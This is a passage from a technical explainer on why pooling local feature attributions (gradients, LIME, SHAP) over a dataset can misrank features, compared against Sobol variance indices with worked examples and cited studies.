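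No single multiplier suits every distribution. For the bounds that connect squared slopes with variance (discussed in a later section), Kucherenko and Iooss list a factor equal to the feature's variance if the feature is normally distributed, about 1.2 times the variance if it is uniform, and four times the variance if it is exponential.

Several attribution methods remove the unit by multiplying each slope by the feature's value. The result then depends on where the scale has its zero. At 0 °C, the product is zero in Celsius but usually not in Fahrenheit, where the value is 32. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) describes a related effect in a linear model. A normally distributed feature with a large coefficient is very important overall, but its score can vanish for an input where its value is close to zero. The paper concludes that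 ranking the scores for one input is unsuitable for deciding which of two features matters more, and better suited to deciding whether a feature matters at all.

Even well-chosen units would not correct the rankings in the earlier examples. In x1 + 0.1·sin(50·x2), both features have the same distribution, so they would be rescaled in the same way and the ranking would still be wrong.

### In a product, the effect belongs to the pair

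For f(x1, x2) = x1·x2, the slope for x1 is the value of x2, and the slope for x2 is the value of x1. At the input (0.1, 0.9), the slopes are 0.9 and 0.1, so the explanation gives x1 nine times the weight of x2. The slope for x1 is large because x2 is large. In *The history of Derivative based Global Sensitivity Analysis*, Kucherenko (2026) writes that when features interact, the slope for one depends on the others, and warns that partial derivatives are reliable only for linear models.

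If x1 is uniform between −1 and 1 and x2 is uniform between −10 and 10, the mean absolute slopes are 5 for x1 and 0.5 for x2. The wide spread of x2 raises the score of x1. Standardising makes the two scores equal, as they should be. But pooled slopes still can't show that the features act only together, and this can put other features in the wrong position in the ranking.

To see this, compare two models with three features, all uniform between −1 and 1.

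| | x1·x2 + 0.4·x3 | x1²/2 + x2²/2 + 0.4·x3 |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes for x1, x2, x3 | x2, x1, 0.4 | x1, x2, 0.4 |
| Total Sobol index of x1 | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| Total Sobol index of x2 | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| Total Sobol index of x3 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

In both models, the slopes for x1 and x2 are each spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the slope for x3 is always 0.4. The two models therefore get identical scores from any rule that aggregates each feature's slopes separately, such as the mean, mean absolute value, mean square, median or maximum. But x3 is the least important feature in the first model and the most important in the second, so every such rule gets at least one of the two rankings wrong.

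### What adding up slopes loses

Pooled slopes show how steep the model is at the data points, but not where each slope occurred or how far the model continued in that direction. This matters even when each term in the model depends on a single feature. Suppose the output rises with slope 1 as x1 goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls with slope −1 until x1 reaches 1. Now add a second term that rises and falls with the same slopes but makes ten small peaks as x2 goes from 0 to 1. Both features have a slope of 1 for half the inputs and −1 for the other half, so they tie on every score computed from the pooled slopes. But the x1 peak is 0.5 high and the x2 peaks are 0.05 high, so x1 accounts for 99% of the variance.

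Averaging is not what causes the loss, because the total Sobol index can also be written as an average. Sobol’ and Kucherenko give the variance that involves a feature as

½ · average of [f(x) − f(x°)]²

where x is a random input and x° is the same input with a new random value for that one feature. Dividing by the variance of the output gives the index. This averages many comparisons, each of which starts from one input, but the comparisons are changes in the output over the distances that the feature actually covers.

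The Sobol calculation adds the signed slopes along each path from x to x° to get the change in output, then squares that change. In x1 + 0.1·sin(50·x2), the rises and falls of the ripple mostly cancel within a path, which is correct because they leave the output almost where it started. In x1² + 0.1·x2, moving x1 from −1 to 0 lowers the output and moving it from 0 to 1 raises it, but the squares of these two changes do not cancel. A plain mean of slopes also cancels slopes from different paths, while a mean of absolute or squared slopes prevents cancellation even within a path, so neither can recover the changes along the paths.

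Even when scores are not slopes, a sensible global score can fail to be the average of the local scores. Harel and colleagues prove that requiring this average conflicts with marginal contribution importance, which scores a feature by the largest gain it brings to any set of other features. Suppose that for one person a feature adds 1 by itself and nothing once a second feature is known, while for another person it adds nothing by itself and 1 once the second feature is known. Each person's local score is 1, so the average is 1. But averaged over the two people, the feature adds 0.5 whether or not the second feature is known, so its global score is 0.5. The conflict comes from taking a maximum, so it does not affect every kind of score, and Harel and colleagues do not say that their properties are the only ones worth having.

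Researchers who work with both local and global importance scores often distinguish between them. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which introduces a method for explaining single predictions on tabular data, calls a global ranking made by averaging such explanations "a coarser and different quantity". In *Learning Topological Features of Ẑ-invariants* (2026), Robinson, Harichurn and colleagues trained networks to recognise properties of geometric spaces from series of whole numbers. They analysed the networks with a gradient-based score, permutation importance and SHAP, and contrasted local sensitivity with global relevance.

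Kucherenko and Iooss report that slope rankings can still match the total Sobol ranking for linear functions and for products of functions of single features, but that the two can differ greatly for highly nonlinear models. *On derivative based global sensitivity criteria* (Sobol, 2010) describes criteria based on derivatives as less reliable but sometimes easier to compute. The slopes alone do not show whether a model's slope ranking matches its Sobol ranking. In the example with a gap, the slopes are the same at every data point, as they would be for a linear model.

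### Would more data or smaller neighbourhoods help?

Using more data points, or measuring slopes over smaller distances, doesn't solve these problems. Sobol’ and Kucherenko prove that as the number of points grows and the steps shrink to zero, the average absolute change per unit of step approaches the mean absolute slope. A larger sample therefore only estimates the same number more precisely. In x1 + 0.1·sin(50·x2), the scores settle at 1 and 3.18, so more data only makes the incorrect ranking more certain. In the example with a gap, new data from the same population also fall on either side of the gap, where the slopes are zero.

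Measuring change over smaller steps can turn a correct ranking into a wrong one. The table shows the average absolute change in x1 + 0.1·sin(50·x2) per unit of step.

| Step | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 2.42 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 3.15 |
| Approaching 0 | 1 | 3.18 |

Measuring with a step of 0.1 or 1 gives the correct order, but at 0.05 or less the measurement captures the slopes of individual waves and wrongly ranks x2 first.

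Random noise in the model's output has a similar effect. *Global Activity Scores* (Yue and Ökten, 2025) tested this on a function of ten features, with coefficients from 1 to 10 and two product terms. Without noise, the mean squared slopes ranked the features in the same order as the total Sobol indices. The paper then added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, about 0.2% of the output's standard deviation, and estimated the slopes with a step of 0.001.

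Dividing by such a small step magnifies the noise a thousandfold. If the noise in the two outputs is independent, it adds 2·(0.01/0.001)² = 200 to every feature's mean squared slope, while the true values run from 9 to 108. Most of the ranking stayed the same, but the relative differences between features shrank. Ten times as much noise adds 20,000, and the important features could no longer be identified from the slope scores. Halving the step would quadruple the added amount. A trained network usually gives the same output each time for the same input, so it has no noise of this kind, but fine ripples in its output can distort exact slopes in much the same way.

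Yue and Ökten replace the slope with the change in the output between two random values of a feature, divided by the distance between those values. At the noise level where the slopes failed, these scores ranked all but two features in the same order as the total Sobol indices. When the noise was ten times stronger, the scores deteriorated too.

The difference also appeared in a standard model of a power grid with 14 nodes, where the features are the power at each node and the output is the voltage at node 9. Node 4 has the second-largest total Sobol index, 0.22, but its slope-based score was almost exactly zero, as were those of nodes 6, 13 and 14. The scores based on longer distances had the same top six nodes as the Sobol indices, in a slightly different order. This is a single engineering model with very uncertain inputs, but it was not designed to make slope-based scores fail.

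Long steps can also miss important features. Kucherenko and Iooss object that the Morris method, with its fixed large step, can't correctly account for effects on a much smaller scale. If the step equals the length of one wave, the output is the same at both ends and the feature scores zero. For x1 + 10·sin(50·x2), a step of 2π/50 would give x2 a score of zero even though it now accounts for 94% of the variance. Yue and Ökten avoid this coincidence by using random distances.

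Dividing by the distance still gives extra weight to steep changes over short distances. In the counterexample of Sobol’ and Kucherenko, Yue and Ökten found that their scores correctly placed x1 and x2 above x3 and x4, but ranked x2 above x1 when the two should tie. Averaging half the squared change in the output, without dividing by the distance, gives the variance in the formula above, and x1 and x2 then tie exactly.

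## What happens when local scores are pooled over a dataset?

LIME explains single predictions, but Ribeiro and colleagues also used it to score each feature over a whole dataset. They used these scores to choose which explanations a person should read. The scores work well for that purpose but rank features poorly. Other ways of pooling LIME's coefficients give better rankings, though each depends on an assumption that can easily fail.

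### Choosing explanations to read

Ribeiro and colleagues designed a procedure called submodular pick for a user who has time to read B explanations. It aims to pick B texts whose explanations together mention the words that matter most, with little repetition.

LIME first explains every text in the dataset. The results fill a table W with one row per text and one column per word, where W_ij is the absolute value of word j's coefficient in the explanation of text i, or 0 if that explanation leaves the word out. Each word then gets a global score:

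I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij)

The coverage of a set V of texts is the total score of all the words that appear in at least one of their explanations:

c(V) = Σ_j I_j · [1 if W_ij > 0 for some text i in V, otherwise 0]

Finding the best set of B texts is NP-hard, so the procedure repeatedly adds the text that raises coverage most. A text never adds more coverage to a set than it would to a smaller part of that set. This property, called submodularity, guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

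In an example with three texts and B = 2, the scores are 0.95 for "dull", 0.60 for "superb", 0.45 for "plot" and 0.32 for "slow".

| Text | Words in its explanation | Coverage alone | Gain after choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | dull 0.5, plot 0.2 | 1.40 | |
| B | dull 0.4, slow 0.1 | 1.26 | 0.32 |
| C | superb 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The procedure picks A and then C. Text B has higher coverage than C on its own, but its main word is already in A. The scores only need to be roughly right for this purpose. If "plot" and "superb" swapped scores, the procedure would still pick A and C.

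Ribeiro and colleagues tested submodular pick on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who had to choose between two classifiers that separate messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The first was trained on the raw messages and relied on words that do not generalise, such as those in the headers. It scored 94.0% on held-out messages but only 57.3% on a new collection of web pages about religion. The second was trained on a cleaned version of the messages and scored 88.6% and 69.0% on the same two tests, so anyone relying on held-out accuracy would have chosen the wrong classifier. Each participant saw six messages, each explained with six words. With 100 participants in each condition, people identified the better classifier much more often when submodular pick selected the messages than when they were chosen at random.

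In another experiment, participants read ten explanations and marked words that the classifier should not use. The researchers retrained it without those words and repeated the process with new participants, for three rounds in all. Participants removed about 200 words on average with submodular pick and 157 with random texts, and the classifiers from the submodular pick group did better on the web pages. Both experiments support submodular pick as a way to choose examples, but neither tested whether the word scores are in the right order.

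Coverage can also count inputs instead of words. In *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction*, Li, Cummings and Mintz (2020) treat each local explanation as valid within a fixed distance of its input. They look for a limited number of explanations that together cover as many data points as possible, each of which must match the model's predictions on a minimum share of the points it covers.

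For a random forest trained on data about Parkinson's disease, their selection covered more patients than submodular pick did, whatever the number of explanations, as expected given that submodular pick maximises something else. They also found a trade-off between coverage and agreement with the forest. In the task with several classes, explanations that had to match the forest on 90% of their points covered only 40–50% of the data, while a simple decision tree fitted to the whole forest covered everything but matched it only about 70% of the time. Each selected explanation still applies only to its own region, so the selection does not produce a ranking of features.

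### Why common words come first

The square root in LIME's score affects coverage but not the order of the words. The score ranks words by their total absolute coefficient, which is the number of explanations that use a word times the average absolute coefficient it has in them.

Suppose a common word has a coefficient of 0.01 in each of 1,000 texts. Its total is 10 and its score is √10 ≈ 3.16. A rarer word with a coefficient of 0.6 in each of five texts has a total of 3 and a score of √3 ≈ 1.73. The common word ranks higher, although it barely affects any prediction and the rarer word can change the predicted class.

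Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, expected this bias towards words such as "the" and "and", and ran the first direct test of LIME's score as a ranking. They used two datasets. The first has 3,000 sentences from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews, half of them positive and half negative. They classified these with an LSTM, a network that reads the words in order, with 85% accuracy. The second is 20 Newsgroups, which has about 20,000 messages in 20 classes. They trained a convolutional network to classify these with about 75% accuracy. They ran LIME on separate test texts and pooled the coefficients in three ways, one of which was LIME's own score.

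Their first alternative is the average absolute coefficient over the texts where the word has one:

I_avg,j = Σ_i |W_ij| / (number of texts i with W_ij ≠ 0)

This removes the effect of frequency. The common word now scores 0.01 and the decisive word 0.6.

Their second alternative keeps LIME's score but reduces it for words whose coefficients are spread over many classes. For each class c, it takes the square root of the word's total absolute coefficient over the texts that the network puts in that class. Dividing by the sum of these roots over all classes gives shares p_cj that add up to 1. The spread of the shares is their entropy:

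H_j = −Σ_c p_cj · log(p_cj)

The entropy is 0 if all the weight falls in one class and largest if every class has the same share. The homogeneity-weighted score is

I_H,j = (1 − (H_j − H_min) / (H_max − H_min)) · I_j

where H_min and H_max are the smallest and largest entropies of any word. If the common word is spread evenly over all 20 newsgroups, its score drops from 3.16 to 0. If the five texts with the decisive word are all in one class, that word keeps its score of 1.73.

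To compare the rankings, van der Linden and colleagues deleted words from each text in the order of the global ranking and recorded how far the probability of the originally predicted class fell. Their measure averages these falls over all texts and over every number of deletions from 0 to K:

AOPC(K) = average over texts of [ 1/(K + 1) · Σ_k (f(x) − f(x without its k top-ranked words)) ]

For example, if the probability goes from 0.9 to 0.6 and then to 0.5 as two words are deleted, the falls from the starting value are 0, 0.3 and 0.4, and AOPC(2) for that text is their average, 0.7/3 ≈ 0.23. A good ranking should give a curve that is high overall and rises steeply at the start. Up to 20 words were deleted from each review sentence and up to 50 from each newsgroup message, and the results were compared with those from deleting words at random.

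LIME's score did only slightly better than random deletion on both datasets. It did no better at the start of the curve, so the words at the top of its ranking affected the predictions no more than randomly chosen words. Both alternatives did clearly better, and their curves were much steeper at the start. The plain average was slightly ahead on the review sentences, while the homogeneity-weighted score was ahead by a larger margin on the newsgroups.

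The lists of top words for each newsgroup fit this result. LIME's score mixed distinctive words with punctuation and common words, while the homogeneity-weighted score produced distinctive words for all eight newsgroups shown.

### What each rule assumes

Van der Linden and colleagues concluded that the choice of pooling rule matters, and their results support this well. They also concluded that pooled explanations can give insight into a whole model. Support for this is weaker because, as they point out, each rule brings its own assumption. Using LIME's score means assuming that frequent words matter more, while averaging means assuming that a word has much the same effect wherever it occurs.

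Suppose a model adds a fixed amount to its output for each of four words, and LIME recovers each amount exactly. The words occur independently of each other in a collection of 2,000 texts. A word that adds an amount a and occurs in a fraction p of the texts contributes a²·p·(1 − p) to the variance of the output. Dividing this by the total variance gives the word's share, which is its total Sobol index.

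| Word | Effect | Texts | LIME's score | Average | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and frequent | 0.5 | 500 | 15.8 | 0.5 | 97.6% |
| Decisive but rare | 0.6 | 5 | 1.73 | 0.6 | 1.9% |
| One-off | 0.7 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.7 | 0.5% |
| Common and weak | 0.01 | 1,000 | 3.16 | 0.01 | 0.05% |

LIME's score ranks the weakest word second. The average ranks a word that occurs once in 2,000 texts first, and the word that accounts for nearly all the variance third. Real collections contain many words that occur only once, and the average for each of these is a single LIME coefficient with all its sampling noise.

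The deletion test hardly penalises this error. It removes the highest-ranked words that each text contains, so a one-off word at the top of the ranking affects only one text, and in that text it should be deleted first. The test therefore measures whether a ranking sensibly orders the words within each text, not whether it identifies the words that matter most across the collection. A rule that ignores frequency is well suited to this, which explains part of the average's advantage over LIME's score.

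The homogeneity-weighted score has a different weakness. It favors words that are typical of one class, which is useful for describing the classes but can hide a word the model relies on everywhere. Suppose "not" has a large effect on the predictions for both positive and negative reviews, and its coefficients add up to the same total in each class. With only two classes, its entropy is then as high as possible, so its score is 0.

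Summing the squared coefficients would rank the four words in the table correctly. *NormLime* (Ahern, Noack and colleagues, 2019) uses the square root of that sum as LIME's global score, although this differs from the 2016 formula. Summing the squares works here because the words act independently and every coefficient equals the word's true effect. Neither condition holds for "not" and "good" in the earlier two-word example.

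All three rules van der Linden and colleagues tested also assume that a coefficient of a given size means the same thing in different texts. They consider this doubtful, because the coefficients depend on how many features share the explanation and on the probability the surrogate is fitted to. The problem is worse for tables, because LIME's scale changes with the bin a value falls in.

Ahern and colleagues try to correct for this with a rule called NormLIME. It multiplies each coefficient's absolute value by its share of the total for that explanation, then averages the results over the explanations that use the feature. A coefficient of 0.5 counts as 0.5 if it is the only one in its explanation, but as 0.25 if the absolute values of the others also add up to 0.5.

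The NormLIME paper tested its pooling rule on a network trained on the MNIST digits. For each digit, people chose which of four pictures best highlighted the pixels that distinguish it from the other digits. NormLIME received 939 of the 1,660 votes, LIME received 438, and two gradient methods shared the rest. But the voters relied on their own knowledge of digits and didn't know what the network had learned, so their votes don't show that NormLIME's pictures describe the network.

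In a second test, Ahern and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked pixels and retrained the network. With either NormLIME's or SHAP's ranking, they could remove half the pixels without any loss of accuracy. When they removed 60% or more, SHAP and LIME did better than NormLIME. However, retraining measures the pixels' predictive value, not how much the original network depended on them.

### Is it the same feature in every input?

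Averaging a feature's scores only makes sense if the feature represents the same thing in every input. This is roughly true of pixels in MNIST, where the digits are centred and about the same size, so a pixel's average score is meaningful. For example, a pixel in the middle of the image is part of the stroke in most 8s and part of the hole in most 0s.

For photographs, however, averaging a patch's coefficient over the dataset is meaningless, because LIME divides each picture into patches separately and numbers them as it goes. Patch 7 may be snow in one picture and a dog's ear in the next. Using fixed pixels instead doesn't help, because the same position shows different things in different photographs. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that a global score for images would need something comparable across pictures, such as the colours in a patch, and left this to future work. But grouping patches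 by colour would put snow together with white shirts.

In the husky experiment, the students matched the highlighted patches across images by recognising snow in them. A program that averaged the coefficients by patch number could not have identified snow as the common feature.

Pooling began with text because the same word has the same spelling in every text. But pooling treats "good" in "not good" and "good" on its own as the same feature, though they can have opposite effects. If the analyst sets LIME to treat each word position as a separate feature, pooling would average the score of the third word in one text with that of the third word in another. Some methods for language models use whole sentences as features, but these almost never recur, so there is usually nothing to average.

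Even though a table's columns mean the same thing in every row, LIME's scores for a column can refer to different conditions. Its binary feature for age might stand for "under 30" in one row and "over 60" in another, and the pooled score combines the two.

### Four summaries of the same scores

Even when the features are comparable, an analyst must choose how to reduce each one's scores to a single number. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) examined this choice using SHAP values. The next section covers whether the mean absolute SHAP value is a sound measure.

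They first interviewed ten developers with experience of such tools. All ten used rankings by mean absolute score somewhere in their work, although some knew that this can hide rare but influential features. Kim and colleagues note that such rankings also leave out direction, uncertainty and stability.

Okeson and colleagues then ranked the same SHAP values in four ways:

- by the mean absolute value
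- by the range, which is the largest score minus the smallest
- by the typical range, from the 5th to the 95th percentile
- by the share of people for whom the feature is among the top three

In one example, a model predicts from US census data whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute score but second by range, because a few people had unusually large losses. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute score, yet it was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Hours worked per week was in the top three for 34% of people, although its mean absolute score was 0.43, compared with 0.73 for capital gain.

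A feature with a moderate effect on everyone can have the same mean score as one with a large effect on a few people. For example, a feature that scores 3 for a fifth of people and 0.16 for the rest also averages 0.73. All four rankings are correct summaries of the same scores. Someone looking for errors in the data might prefer the range, while someone describing a typical prediction might prefer the share of top-three places.

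Seven of the ten developers took part in the main study. They first saw the usual ranking and described what the model had learned, how they would explain it to others and how they would look for faults. They then answered the same questions with all four rankings in front of them.

Most developers had initially based their description on the few top-ranked features. After seeing the other rankings they became less certain, and one no longer knew which ranking to trust. Five used the disagreements as starting points for investigation. One of them concluded that outliers had probably put capital gain in the top three by mean absolute value. Another, working with a model of mortality risk, looked more closely at diastolic blood pressure and found a group of patients with unrealistic values below 20, which suggests an error in the data. Three developers instead looked for features that ranked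 highly every time.

The developers objected mainly to the time it takes to compare four rankings. The study had only seven participants, all of whom saw the rankings in the same order, and each session lasted about an hour. It did not measure whether the participants' understanding of the model became more accurate. It was still appropriate for them to become less certain, because their first descriptions were based on one of several equally correct rankings.

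### Tests from 2026

More recent work has checked pooled scores by retraining models, planting known features in the data, and switching off parts of a network.

*AGOP-IxG* tested five attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP, first on single predictions and then with their scores pooled over a dataset. The single-prediction tests used synthetic data, where the correct scores are known from the rule that generated the data. LIME's rank correlation with the correct scores was 0.70 when the rule was linear, but 0.36 and 0.23 on two nonlinear tasks, the lowest of the five methods on both.

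The paper then scaled the absolute scores for each prediction to add up to 1 and averaged each method's scores over two real datasets. It replaced the top 5% to 50% of features with their average values, retraining the network each time. A better ranking should make accuracy fall faster. LIME's ranking was the best of the five for credit card defaults and third for the census data on income, and all five were within about 2.5% of each other.

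The near-tie is weak evidence that pooling can turn poor local scores into a decent ranking, because the test had little power to separate good rankings from bad ones. Removing up to half of the features reduced accuracy only slightly, whichever ranking was used. Converted to average accuracy over the range of removals, the census results lie between 78.8% and 80.1%, against 81.5% with every feature in place. For credit card defaults, they lie between 74.9% and 76.7%, against 77.4%.

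The methods differ much more clearly in a test with planted features. Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2026), in *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction*, generated series with 40 channels (signals recorded in parallel), of which only 20 carry information about the class. They ranked the channels once by the absolute value of each channel's mean score, which penalises channels whose scores change sign, and once by the mean of the absolute scores. They cut off each ranking where the scores level out and kept the channels that remained in both.

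Serramazza and colleagues tried two local methods, SHAP and feature ablation, which replaces one channel at a time and records the change in output. Both methods need a replacement for the missing channel, and they compared zeros with an average series built from the training data.

| Local method | Replacement for a missing channel | Informative channels kept, of 20 | Uninformative channels kept, of 20 |
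|---|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | average series | 19 | 0 |
| SHAP | average series | 9 | 0 |
| Feature ablation | zeros | 4 | 0 |
| SHAP | zeros | 2 | 0 |

Every row used the same classifier and pooling rules, so the differences come from the local scores. No version kept a useless channel, which suggests that a high pooled score is good evidence that a feature matters. But three of the four versions discarded more than half of the useful channels, so a low score is poor evidence that a feature doesn't matter. The cut-off may explain part of this, because even a ranking with all 20 useful channels at the top would lose most of them if the cut-off kept only the first few.

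On four real datasets, the selections removed at least 80% of the channels on average, and classifiers trained on the remaining channels were about as accurate as those trained on all of them. Feature ablation with the average series, which was clearly the best version on synthetic data, had the lowest accuracy of the four versions on these datasets. Pooled scores can therefore help shrink a dataset, but nobody can say in advance which version will work best.

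The pooled score also depends on which predictions are included. In *An Explainable Failure Prediction Framework for Neural Networks in Radio Access Networks*, Papry, Spinnato and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict whether a mobile network's radio link will fail the next day. Failures make up only 0.3% of the rural data and 0.06% of the urban data. They averaged signed SHAP values over correctly predicted failures alone, so the result describes what pushes the model towards predicting a failure when it is right, and leaves out false alarms and missed failures.

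Weather had almost no importance in this average for a transformer-based model. Papry and colleagues therefore removed the weather data and the parts of the network that processed it, which cut the number of parameters from 13,400 to 5,800. The F1 score, which combines the share of failures found with the share of alarms that were correct, rose by 4% on rural data and 20% on urban data. But a second model with a different architecture, trained on the same task, did give weight to temperature, rain and humidity. The low score for weather therefore applies only to the first model and does not show that weather is unimportant for radio links.

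Retraining the same architecture can also change a ranking. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) deals with strongly correlated features, where networks trained from different random starts can rely on different features. Averaging over inputs reduces this variation but cannot remove it. If the pooled scores differ between trained models, the scores for single inputs differ at least as much on average.

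In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared pooled and local scores directly. They split the internal activity of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, into 32,768 concept units similar to those in Anthropic's attribution graphs. Each unit is the same in every sentence, so the problem of patch 7 does not arise.

They trained small classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from these units, and used SHAP to score each unit's contribution. Then, for each of 100 sentences, they switched off the highest-scoring units one at a time and measured how GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed. The table gives the average rank correlation between the scores and these changes for linear classifiers.

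| Units compared | What the score should predict | SHAP for that sentence | SHAP pooled over sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | size of the change | 0.41 | −0.27 |
| Active in the sentence | size of the change | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Active in the sentence | direction of the change | 0.14 | −0.31 |

Pooled scores do very badly in the first row because many units with high pooled scores are inactive in any one sentence, and switching off an inactive unit changes nothing. Among active units, the pooled scores predicted the size of the change from switching off a unit about as well as the local scores did. When the classifier was a small neural network, the pooled scores did better, at 0.37 against 0.08.

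The negative correlation for direction means that units with higher pooled scores tended to push the sentence the opposite way, whereas the local scores weakly predicted the correct direction. All of these correlations are low, perhaps partly because SHAP explained the small classifiers while the switching-off test measured GPT-2 itself. Within those limits, averaging kept most of the information about which active units have large effects but lost the information about which way they push.

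## Does averaging Shapley values give a sound ranking instead?

Averaging Shapley values gives a better ranking than averaging slopes, but not a reliable one. Averaged SHAP values avoid the worst errors of averaged slopes, and a score near zero can justify dropping a feature if the analyst first shuffles the data. There is no comparable guarantee for the order of the remaining features.

### How to calculate a SHAP value

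In game theory, the Shapley value divides a group's winnings among its players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied it to models under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). The features are the players, and the winnings are the difference between one prediction and the model's average output.

For an input x and a set S of features, let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in S keep their values from x and the other features take theirs from random rows of the data. With d features, the SHAP value of feature i is

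φ_i = (1/d) · Σ over all sets S without i of [v(S with i) − v(S)] / C(d − 1, |S|)

where |S| is the number of features in S and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. Each bracket is the change in the average output when feature i also keeps its value. The formula averages these changes over all sets of one size, and then over all sizes.

Take the small network f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(x1 − x2) at the input (0.8, 0.7).

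| Features that keep their values | Average output v |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| x1 | 0 |
| x2 | 0.2 |
| both | 0.4 |

Fixing x1 raises the average output by 0 if x2 is free and by 0.2 if x2 is already fixed, so its SHAP value, the mean of the two, is 0.1. Fixing x2 raises the average by 0.2 if x1 is free and by 0.4 if x1 is already fixed, so its SHAP value is 0.3. The two SHAP values sum to the output, 0.4. The slopes at this input are 0 for x1 and 2 for x2. x1 has a nonzero SHAP value despite its zero slope because SHAP compares 0.8 with every other value x1 could take, including low values at which the output is smaller.

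A second way to fill in the free features uses only rows that match the fixed values. The two versions agree if the features are independent, but if they are correlated, the second can credit a feature that the model ignores. For example, if x1 and x2 are always equal and the model outputs x1, each gets half the credit. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that the first version is more widely used because matching rows are hard to sample. The calculations below use the first version.

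### KernelSHAP is a weighted fit, like LIME

A model with 20 features has about a million sets S, so software usually estimates SHAP values. The most popular method, KernelSHAP, fits the same kind of linear surrogate as LIME. It drops LIME's complexity penalty and replaces the distance-based weights with

π(S) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|)]

With four features, a copy that keeps one or three of them has a weight of 0.25, and a copy that keeps two has a weight of 0.125. The weight is infinite for a copy that keeps all the features or none, so the surrogate must match the model exactly in both cases, a constraint that LIME doesn't have.

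In the earlier example with the text "not good", LIME with equal weights gave 0.65 − 0.40·(not) + 0.10·(good), which predicts 0.35 where the classifier outputs 0.2. With the empty text as the starting point, KernelSHAP gives 0.50 − 0.40·(not) + 0.10·(good), which matches the classifier exactly on "not good" and on the empty text but is 0.3 too low for each of the two one-word texts. The coefficients match LIME's here because there are only two words; with three or more they generally differ.

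Lundberg and Lee proved that these weights produce Shapley values, and that only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. The scores add up to the prediction (local accuracy), and a feature absent from the input gets no credit (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature's contribution to every set of features rises or stays the same, that feature's score does not fall (consistency). With its usual settings, LIME violates local accuracy, consistency or both.

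### The case for averaging

*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) makes the main case for combining SHAP values into a global explanation of a model. It introduces an algorithm that computes the values exactly for models made of decision trees, which removes sampling noise and makes it practical to explain every row of a dataset. One of the paper's datasets covers 14,407 people and 79 features, with risk of death over 20 years as the outcome.

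They argue that comparing scores is meaningful only if the method is consistent. An older method for trees was not, so a change that made a model rely more on a feature could lower that feature's score. SHAP scores are also all in the units of the model's output, whatever the units of the features, and they account for the whole prediction. They think combining many SHAP scores shows the model's global structure while staying faithful to each prediction. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) likewise presents local attributions as a way to understand which features are important globally.

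SHAP values depend on how much the output changes over the distances that features actually cover, so their averages correctly rank the features in several examples where the mean absolute slope gets the ranking wrong.

| Model | Mean absolute slopes of x1 and x2 | Mean absolute SHAP values of x1 and x2 | Feature with the larger share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + 0.1·sin(50·x2) | 1 and 3.18 | 1.57 and 0.06 | x1 |
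| x1 + x2¹⁰⁰ | 1 and 1 | 0.25 and 0.02 | x1 |
| Step in a gap in x1, plus 0.01·x2 | 0 and 0.01 | 0.5 and 0.0025 | x1 |
| The small ReLU network | 0.5 and 1 | 0.08 and 0.25 | x2 |

But the three properties apply to single predictions and do not carry over to the average. If the features are independent, every feature's signed SHAP values average zero, so a ranking has to use absolute values. The averages of these absolute values need not add up to the output's average distance from its mean. In the ReLU network they total 1/3, while that distance is 1/4. Consistency also fails, because a change to the model that raises a SHAP value from −3 to −1 lowers its absolute value.

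Främling (2023), in *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI*, argues that SHAP measures a feature's influence rather than its importance. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average value. Främling calls this product influence and uses "importance" for the weight alone. A course worth many credits is important for the final grade, but it has zero influence for a student who got the average mark in it.

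Averaging absolute Shapley values over many students partly resolves this objection, since the result is the course's weight times the typical distance of a mark from the average. The result is still small for a heavily weighted course in which everyone gets nearly the same mark. This is reasonable if importance means a share of the variation in grades, but not if it means how far a mark could move the grade.

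### A feature can decide the output and still score zero

Even when a feature has the lowest possible score, a SHAP value of zero at every data point, the model may still depend on it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show this with an example in which all the data lie on a ring in the plane. The first feature's SHAP value is zero everywhere on the ring, yet the model's output visibly changes with that feature.

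This can happen because the calculation combines the first feature of one point with the second feature of another, and many of these combinations fall in the hole of the ring or in the corners outside it. The model's outputs there don't affect any real prediction, but they do affect the SHAP values, so someone could choose outputs there that cancel the feature's real effect.

A smaller case can be checked by hand. Suppose the data consist of four equally common points, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the model is f(x1, x2) = x1·(1 − 4·x2²). The table shows the model's outputs, with the data points in bold.

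| | x1 = −1 | x1 = 0 | x1 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 = 1 | 3 | **0** | −3 |
| x2 = 0 | **−1** | 0 | **1** |
| x2 = −1 | 3 | **0** | −3 |

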